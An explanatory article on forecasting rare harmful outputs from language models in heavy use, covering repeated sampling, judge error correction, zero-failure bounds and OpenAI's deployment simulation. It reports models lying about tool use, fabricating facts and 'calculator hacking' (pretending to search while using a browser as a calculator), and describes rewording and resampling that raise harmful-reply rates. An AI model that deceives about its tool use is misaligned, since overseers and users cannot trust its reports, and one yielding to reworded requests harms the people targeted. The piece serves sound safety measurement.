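# Forecasting rare AI harms under heavy use: from small test samples to decisions on safeguards

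## Why one test attempt and millions of uses give different answers

Forecasting rare AI harms means estimating how often an AI model will produce harmful output in heavy use, based on tests that cover only a tiny fraction of that use. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding agents, which takes in text (a query, or prompt) and writes a reply. Before release, developers send the model requests it should refuse and count how often it complies. They also look for misbehaviour that no user asked for, such as deception. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that an evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model may process billions of queries every day. A test of that size will almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in a million replies, but the fault will appear about a thousand times a day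 if the model answers a billion queries daily.

This can happen even if the model doesn't change between the test and the release, the users are no more hostile than the testers, and the test result is accurate.

### One query, many possible replies

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model's later probabilities depend on the tokens already picked, so an unlikely pick near the start can change the rest of the reply. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At 1.0, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 (greedy decoding) the software always picks the most likely one.

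A model can therefore refuse a request a thousand times and comply with the identical request on the next try. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the model's random picks) at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. Even at temperature 0, about 5% to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the graphics chips and inconsistent labelling.

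So a query is best described by its elicitation probability, p, the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. This probability depends on the model and its settings, such as temperature.

### From one reply to a million

Suppose a model gives n replies, each with the same chance p of being harmful, and suppose the outcomes are independent. One reply is safe with probability 1 − p. Independent chances multiply, so all n replies are safe with probability (1 − p)^n. That gives two formulas:

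- chance of at least one harmful reply = 1 − (1 − p)^n
- expected number of harmful replies = np

The exposure, n, is the number of relevant queries the model handles in a stated period. When each query gets one reply, the aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n replies is harmful.

If p = 1 in a million and n = 1 million queries a day, the expected number of harmful replies is 1 a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is only 63%. This is because the chance of none is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, which is very nearly 1/e, or 0.37. Out of 100 days, about 37 have no harmful replies, 37 have exactly one, and 26 have two or more, which brings the average up to one.

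Specialists make this mistake too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same case in a footnote and sets the chance of at least one failure equal to np, which is 1 here. This approximation works when np is small. At np = 0.1, it gives 10%, while the true chance is 9.5%. At np = 3 the true chance is 95%, and by np = 10 it is so close to 100% that it no longer helps to compare models. From there on, the expected number of failures is more useful. If a single instance of the harm would be a disaster, the chance of at least one matters more, and a provider would want np to be far below 1.

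Real queries don't all have the same failure probability p. The expected number of failures is still n times the average p, taken over the queries people actually send, even if failures in different replies are dependent. But the chance of at least one failure can't be calculated from n and the average p alone. If failures cluster, for example because a fault in the serving software affects every reply for an hour, the same expected number can mean eleven months with few or no failures and many in a single afternoon. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also multiplies query volume by failure rate, and offers the product as a first approximation that leaves out correlated, adaptive and adversarial behaviour.

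### What a one-attempt evaluation measures

A one-attempt evaluation takes one output per prompt and reports the share that are harmful. If a model answers 1,000 prompts and the judge (the person, rule or model that labels each output) marks 10 outputs as harmful, the result is 1%.

One reply per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average rate on those prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the score on each question as that question's own mean plus a random part that averages zero, so the random parts tend to cancel over many questions. A single reply to a prompt with p = 2% is a poor estimate of that prompt's rate, since it scores either 0 or 1, but the average over all prompts is right in expectation. Fifty replies per prompt would leave the expected result unchanged and make the estimate more precise, but the gain is limited because part of the noise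 comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's worked example, with right-or-wrong scoring and difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and no amount of repetition cuts it by more than two thirds.

The test has to sample at the settings that users will get. Lowering the temperature to make results steadier can bias them. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions in which this alone moves the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. In safety tests, the bias will probably make the model look safer than it is. If a request has a 2% chance of producing a harmful reply at temperature 1.0, greedy decoding will usually produce a refusal every time.

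People misjudge danger when they read a safety percentage without multiplying it by the number of relevant queries. Developers often summarise safety as a rate. Anthropic, for instance, describes Claude Opus 5 as maintaining high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests. A rate of 99.9% would look excellent as a test score, but over a million relevant queries it would mean about a thousand harmful replies.

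A test of ordinary size also has almost no chance of catching a failure rate far below one over the number of prompts. If a model's failure rate is 1 in a million, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 1%. Nearly all such tests therefore show no failures, which is also the result for a model that never fails. At ten million queries a day, however, the three models would produce about 10, 100 and 0 harmful replies. A test of 1,000 prompts with no failures only puts an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 on the rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

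Some users also make the same request repeatedly. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Testing each model with one reply per randomly drawn prompt would give statistically indistinguishable results. After 100 attempts at each prompt, however, the first model would have failed at least once on 63% of prompts and the second on 1%.

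### Unequal queries

Most models lie between those extremes. Suppose half the requests have p = 0 and the other half have p = 2%, for an average of 1%, and someone tries each request 100 times. Attack success at N (ASR@N) is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

The two halves of the prompts have to be calculated separately. Prompts with p = 0 never produce a harmful response. Prompts with p = 2% produce at least one in 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. Averaged over both halves, the probability is half of 87%, or 43%. Using the average p = 1% for every prompt gives 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, which is too high.

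The two calculations nearly agree after 10 attempts, at 9.6% and 9.1%, but after 1,000 they give 100% and 50%. Attempts at a request that cannot fail add nothing to ASR@N, and neither do further attempts at one that has already failed, because each request counts only once. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write the general rule as an integral, which amounts to applying 1 − (1 − p)^N to each request separately and then averaging the results. Averaging p first overstates ASR@N whenever p differs between requests and N is more than 1.

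The opposite mistake is just as easy to make and worse for safety. A tester who sees 1% of requests succeed may assume that only those requests are vulnerable and expect ASR@100 to be 1% as well. With an average success rate of 1% per attempt, ASR@100 can be anywhere from 1% to 63%, and one-attempt data cannot narrow that range. Sampling each request repeatedly can narrow it, but with 100 samples per request, a success rate of 1 in 10,000 will usually look like zero. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the slow growth of ASR@N at large N to requests with very small success rates.

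This spread doesn't change the result when many users each ask a different thing once. If 100 users each send one query drawn at random from the same half-and-half mixture, the chance of at least one harmful reply is still 63%, because each new query carries an average risk of 1%. With the same average risk, the chance is 43% when one person makes a single request from that mixture 100 times, so a forecast has to state which case it covers.

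Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the effect in real models. They tested 100 harmful prompts on two sizes of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, collecting 49 replies per prompt at each of 49 sampling settings. The average one-reply success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success rate on many prompts but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above, enough to give 49 attempts a fair chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing a one-reply rate with a best-of-many rate to a drug trial that compares two-year survival in one arm with three-year survival in the other.

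### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell and colleagues reported the largest gap between one reply and many. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, with no wording designed to get around refusals. Five small, safety-trained open models answered each request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and replies scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

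| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models on either measure, gave harmful replies to one of the 313 requests (0.3%) on a single attempt and to 56 (17.9%) after 1,000 samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. This was the only change in the ranking. A buyer choosing between those two models on a quick test could easily have picked the one that gives harmful replies to more requests when users keep trying.

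The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts, not the share of replies that were harmful. A request whose p is 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, but someone who sends it once will almost always get a refusal. The requests that weren't counted may have even smaller rates. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The greedy reply is not a random draw from the replies at temperature 1.0, so the columns differ in sampling method as well as number of attempts.

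A smaller experiment comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B at temperature 0.8, without rewording them. With one reply per request, none of the 50 succeeded. With 100 replies per request, half succeeded according to a judge model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. All 50 succeeded by a cruder measure that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase. Some of the replies were incoherent or irrelevant to the request.

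That disagreement matters for the 10,000-reply figures because, when one bad label is enough to count a request, false alarms accumulate by the same formula as real failures. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests after 10,000 replies to each, even if the model never misbehaved. The Olmo result is somewhat reassuring because, if every one of its flags were a false alarm, spread evenly over the requests, the judge's error rate would be about 2 in 100,000. But Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can err at different rates on different models' replies, so the Olmo result doesn't rule out false alarms in the Llama figures. The large rise from one reply to many is probably real. The exact percentages are less reliable, and they don't carry over to large commercial models, since none of the five models is one.

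Smaller repeated-sampling studies have similar results. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that more samples per prompt kept revealing more harmful behaviour, with diminishing returns past a moderate number. This is expected, because the first samples expose the prompts with large p, and the remaining harmful behaviour takes hundreds or thousands of samples to find. Larsen's advice to take ten samples per prompt when pooling across temperatures is sound for finding a prompt's usual label, but ten samples are far too few for finding a one-in-a-thousand exception.

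Broadwater's two studies of safety under repeated inference use the same method and the same four models, so they amount to one line of evidence. In the first, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B answered 90 prompts from a safety benchmark at temperature 0. With three replies per prompt, they scored nearly the same, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 replies per prompt, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. These failures include gibberish and replies that sidestep a harmful request without refusing it outright. The rates for harmful replies alone were 5.4% and 1.3%.

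Extra replies cannot explain all of that contrast. With the same prompts and settings, the average over three replies should match the average over a hundred, apart from noise. Under the benchmark's own marking (half a mark for a failure to refuse, nothing for harmful or incoherent text), the labels from the 100-reply run give Gemma a score of about 0.88. That is too far from 0.978 to be due to chance, so some difference in scoring must account for much of the gap.

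In the second study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three replies. A prompt with a 5% chance of failure per reply will pass a three-reply test 86% of the time, but a 100-reply test less than 1% of the time. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates operational risk. Shallow testing does undercount the prompts on which a model can fail, but it doesn't systematically underestimate the average failure rate.

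## Specifying the harmful event, the queries and the amount of use

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means little until the forecaster has specified the harmful event and its severity, the judge, the query distribution (the population of queries, with their frequencies), the unit, the period and the exposure. Changing any one of these can greatly alter the forecast for the same model.

### The event and its severity

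Suppose the event is that a model gives instructions for making chlorine gas. Anthropic's researchers measured this in three ways. First, they calculated the probability of one exact sentence of instructions. This takes little compute, but it leaves out the same instructions in a different word order. Second, they calculated the probability that the model names the key ingredient after someone has written the sentence up to that point. This gives higher probabilities, but it applies only to attackers who can write the opening of the model's reply. Third, they sampled whole replies and counted those that mentioned the ingredient anywhere. This comes closest to the real event but takes the most compute, and it would also count a safety warning that names the ingredient.

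Many judges give a score, so someone has to choose the cut-off at which an output counts as harmful. In their tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, Angell and colleagues required a score of at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. A lower cut-off would raise the measured rate for the same outputs. A single cut-off also hides severity. A reply that leaves out a helpline number and a reply that helps someone plan a suicide may both fail the same test, so a provider needs a separate rate for each level of harm.

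### Turning usage figures into exposure

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and OpenAI's agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had more than 35 million, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* gives OpenAI's latest disclosed figure for messages as more than 2.5 billion a day. That figure is older than the user count, so the current volume is probably higher.

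Only a small part of this traffic is relevant to any one harm. Take messages from people who may be thinking of suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The yearly exposure is then:

2.5 billion messages a day × 0.0005 × 365 days = about 456 million messages

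If 1 in a million of the replies were harmful, there would be about 456 harmful replies a year, rising to about 4,560 if the rate were 1 in 100,000. The exposure is a rough figure. OpenAI describes the 0.05% as a current best estimate that may change materially, and it accepts some false alarms from its detection system to find more of the real cases.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is 1.8 million people a week. We can't calculate the number of messages from this figure, because one person may send many and the estimate for users leaves out the implicit signs that the estimate for messages includes. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 gives 94 million, which would be the number of people affected in a year only if they were different people every week.

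The unit of use should depend on the harm. For a request for dangerous instructions, a single message and its reply are enough. For self-harm, the whole conversation may be better, since OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages. The failure rate and the exposure must use the same unit. If each reply in a 20-reply conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, about 2% of conversations will contain a failure. Multiplying that 2% by the number of replies would overstate the harm about twentyfold.

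For agents, the natural unit of use is the task, but published figures are rarely in tasks. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models, processes more than 15 billion tokens a minute. That is about 22 trillion tokens a day, which could mean 22 billion requests of 1,000 tokens or 220 million agent tasks of 100,000 tokens.

The amount of use also grows during the forecast period. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and have by then tried twice as many kinds of task. A yearly forecast based on last month's traffic will probably be too low for a growing service.

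A provider's specification for the suicide example might look like this:

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Event and severity | A reply that encourages or assists suicide; lesser failings get their own rate |
| Judge | A model screens every sampled reply, and two clinicians review each flag |
| Query distribution | Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, in all languages, as often as users send them |
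| Unit | One message and its reply |
| Period | One year |
| Exposure | About 456 million messages |

### Aggregate risk, worst-query risk and behaviour frequency

Anthropic's study defines three ways to summarize the risk. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the elicitation probabilities of n queries drawn from the query distribution.

- **Aggregate risk** = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the chance of at least one harmful output.
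- **Worst-query risk** = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
- **Behaviour frequency** = the share of queries in the distribution whose p is above a chosen threshold, τ.

The formula for aggregate risk is the earlier 1 − (1 − p)^n, but with a separate p for each query. It still assumes that failures are independent. Worst-query risk tends to rise with n, because a larger draw is more likely to include a query with a very high p, so forecasters have to extrapolate it from the tested queries to the full exposure. Behaviour frequency depends on τ but not on n.

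The measures can disagree completely. Here are three imaginary models, each of which answers a million queries once:

| Model | Aggregate risk | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency (τ = 50%) | Expected harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: p is 1 in a million for every query | 63% | 1 in a million | 0 | 1 |
| B: p is 90% for one query and 0 for the rest | 90% | 90% | 1 in a million | 0.9 |
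| C: p is 2% for every query | almost 100% | 2% | 0 | 20,000 |

Aggregate risk is a suitable measure when one output is enough to cause the harm, as with working instructions for a biological weapon. Model A's aggregate risk is nearly as high as model B's, although no single query to model A is likely to produce a harmful output. Anthropic's researchers also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no query had a high elicitation probability.

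Worst-query risk is useful for assessing prompts that work reliably and that people can share. If someone posts model B's one bad query online and 10,000 people try it, the model will give about 9,000 harmful replies, whereas model A has no such query. Behaviour frequency also shows how hard a reliable prompt is to find. If it is 1 in a million, an attacker who writes queries like those in the distribution would need about a million of them on average to find one. The threshold τ should have a practical meaning. For example, when Anthropic's researchers gave a model questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned, they set τ at 50% because above that point the misaligned answer becomes the most likely choice.

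Some harms are diffuse. One flattering reply or slightly wrong piece of health advice does little damage, but millions of them add up. Model C is by far the worst of the three for this kind of harm, but none of Anthropic's measures reflects how bad it is. Its aggregate risk is already at its maximum, its worst query looks mild, and its behaviour frequency is zero. The expected number of harmful outputs, n times the average p, is the better measure. Behaviour frequency can still give a lower bound on that number. If 1% of queries have a p above 50%, the average p must be above 0.5%.

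### How much the wording matters

All of these measures depend on which queries people send and how they word them. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their 313 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. Grok-3 refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. They then estimated the chance of a harmful reply to each version with importance sampling, which draws replies from a more failure-prone model and reweights them to estimate the original model's rate.

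The rewordings could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful reply when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and a 28% chance when asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". For Phi-4, rewording a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised the probability from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

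Those are the worst of 25 rewordings, so the typical shift is smaller, and the highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be somewhat too high. The tiny starting values are also nearly impossible to check, since a rate of 5 in a trillion means one failure in 200 billion replies. The high values are better supported, because when Angell and colleagues sampled ordinary replies to the worst rewordings, the results agreed with the estimates. But all the models were small and open, and larger commercial models may be less sensitive to wording.

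A single rewording can make a forecast far too low. Suppose users chose equally often among the original xenophobia request and its 25 rewordings. The rewording that draws harmful replies 28% of the time would by itself raise Llama's average rate to at least 28%/26, or 1.1%. A million such queries would then produce more than 10,000 harmful replies, while the forecast based on the original wording would be 0.13.

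A test therefore needs queries in roughly the proportions in which users send them. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) handle the equivalent problem at Pinterest by measuring the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, rather than the share of posts that break the rules, because some posts get far more views than others. Likewise, a wording that a thousand people use with a chatbot should count a thousand times. The queries should also reflect the languages people use. According to OpenAI, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, so an English-only test provides no direct evidence about most of them.

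Deliberately hard test sets cause the opposite error, an overestimate. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time. Applying the remaining 9% to 456 million messages would give 41 million failures a year. This is not a valid estimate, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

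### When the judge is wrong

Rare harms need an extremely accurate judge. Suppose a model writes a million outputs and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 10, are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the safe ones (its false-positive rate). It will flag:

- 10 × 0.9 = 9 harmful outputs
- 999,990 × 0.0001 = about 100 safe outputs

The judge reports about 109 cases, of which 9 are real, and the failure rate appears to be 11 times its true value. The judge is right about 99.99% of safe outputs, but safe outputs outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1, so even this small error rate produces more false positives than there are real cases.

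Dobi and colleagues give the general formula:

flagged share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true rate, r the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. When θ is very small, f affects the estimate most. Missing a tenth of the harmful outputs lowers the estimate by a tenth at most, while a false-positive rate equal to the true rate roughly doubles it.

A judge can also make a system look safer than it is by missing failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge model for customer-transaction agents that detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and flagged nothing in one setting. When a judge misses that much, a flagged share near zero is almost no evidence that the failure rate is low.

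The most direct way to deal with false alarms is to have people check every flagged output. In the example, that means 109 checks instead of a million. If the reviewers are right every time, 9 cases remain, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the true count of 10. But reviewers aren't always right. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Dobi and colleagues found that false alarms at Pinterest were mostly borderline material, which a more precise definition of the event might settle.

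**Measured error rates.** Reviewing flagged outputs can't reveal the harmful ones the judge missed. In the example, one harmful output is among almost a million unflagged ones, and a random check would almost certainly not find it. A provider can instead measure sensitivity on outputs already known to be harmful, such as those from adversarial testing, though these may be easier to recognise than failures in ordinary use. To measure the false-positive rate, the provider needs a large number of outputs that people have confirmed as safe. If the judge flags none of 1,000 such outputs, the provider can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, a limit 30 times the rate in the example.

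**Correcting the estimate.** With both error rates in hand, the provider can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to models used as judges and added a confidence interval. In the example, the correction gives (0.000109 − 0.0001)/(0.9 − 0.0001), or 1 in 100,000, which is the correct rate.

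The estimate is right only because the example assumes exact error rates. If the provider had measured the false-positive rate as 0.9 in 10,000 instead of 1, the estimate would double. At 1.1 in 10,000 it would fall below zero, and *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that a negative rate is meaningless. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the provider would need about 5 million human-checked safe outputs to reduce the standard error from measuring the false-positive rate to half the true rate of harmful outputs. Even if the provider knew both error rates exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would give an estimate of 10 harmful outputs per million a standard error of about 12. Human review of all the flags would cut that standard error to about 3.

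Correcting for the judge's errors works much better for more common harms. If the true rate and the false-positive rate were both 1 in 1,000, and the provider knew the judge's error rates exactly, a million outputs would give an estimate with a standard error of about 5% of the true rate. Dobi and colleagues' rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the share of outputs flagged. In the rare-harm example, the false-positive rate is more than nine tenths of that share.

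The judge's error rates also have to be measured on the kind of outputs it will grade. Dobi and colleagues give human reviewers a random subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample, so that the measured errors reflect the content users see. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one set of measured error rates for several models assumes the judge errs equally often on all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this assumption can fail, so a provider should measure the judge's error rates again on each new model's outputs.

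## Estimating failure rates from realistic traffic

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to collect replies to realistic queries and count the failures. The number of replies limits how small a rate this method can detect, however realistic the queries are.

### What a test with no failures can rule out

Suppose a model answers m independent queries and the judge finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

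(1 − p)^m = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/m

A failure rate above 3/m would have produced at least one failure in m replies more than 95% of the time. Ruling out a rate of p therefore takes about 3/p replies without a failure. The last column of this table shows each rate multiplied by the 456 million messages a year in the suicide example.

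| Failure rate to rule out | Replies needed, with no failures | Harmful replies a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 456,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 45,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4,560 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 456 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 5 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 0.5 |

If a test of m queries produces no failures, the expected number of failures over n queries in use could still be as high as about 3n/m. Even if the test is as large as the whole deployment, that upper limit is about three failures.

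One failure in the test raises the upper bound to 4.7/m, and two raise it to 6.3/m. Measuring a rate precisely takes many more replies than ruling out a rate that high. With k failures, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so reducing it to 10% of the estimate takes about 100 failures. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that requires about 10 million replies.

The bound also assumes that the queries are independent draws from the query distribution and that the judge catches every failure. Thirty replies to each of 100 prompts give less evidence than 3,000 independent trials, because the sample has only 100 chances to include a prompt that triggers a rare failure. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/m.

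### The argument from software reliability

Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour flight must not exceed 1 in a billion, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, one copy running continuously would take 1.14 million years on average to fail. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

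Extrapolating from the improvement as bugs are fixed doesn't avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithm of one program's failure rate as its testers removed bugs. According to that line, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a program run for a time t₀ without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

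t₀/(t₀ + t)

The chance of a second failure-free period as long as the first is therefore only 50%. The same formula works for replies. After a million clean replies, the chance that the next million will all be clean is 50%. The chance falls to 9% for the next 10 million and 0.1% for the next billion.

An observer with good prior reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe that figure before starting. A good track record is weaker evidence than it seems. If all n earlier products of a development method met their target, and nothing else is known, the next one has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its own. For an AI developer with five safe releases, that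 is 86%, and the formula assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, recommends probabilistic testing but says that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to language models. Flight software is so hard to test because it has to run in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second. A provider can run many copies of a language model at once, so a test of 3 million replies is feasible. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a billion would take 3 billion replies, more than ChatGPT's last disclosed daily volume, and the judge would have to label them all. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer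 often takes much longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini add that the test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, which deliberately difficult safety tests are not.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI gets representative inputs by reusing its own traffic, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

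1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze the grader's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
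5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Keeping the graders fixed prevents changes in grading from being mistaken for changes in the model. The method replays only one reply per conversation, so it can't capture how users would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

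Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine were mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing the results of a tool. The sample left out business and API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rates may differ in the excluded traffic.

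The denominator of these rates also includes replies of every kind. GPT-5.4's self-harm rate was 3.7 per 100,000 replies, and most of those 100,000 replies were to people asking about something else. An estimate of the yearly number of failures should therefore multiply this rate by all the traffic. Multiplying it by only the 456 million suicide-related messages would greatly underestimate the number.

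### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, covering 20 behaviours for each of three releases. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

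The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, and almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with rates that vary so widely. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

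Here are seven of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

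The simulation's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. Its least accurate was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The actual rate was 352 cases per million replies, 21 times the forecast of 17.

Overall, the simulation did not beat a forecast of no change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures they later counted. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools roughly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

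The simulation did better on the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate than the no-change forecast for eight of them. Providers most need to know about these behaviours, but nobody can identify them before release.

**Comparison with challenging prompts.** OpenAI's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) also report results on challenging prompts, which are real user prompts that drew bad replies from earlier models. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did in seven (54%). Three of the six misses were for extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't show a change, although with GPT-5.1, for example, the rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000. Without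 extremism, the simulation's lead is much smaller, at nine of ten cases to seven.

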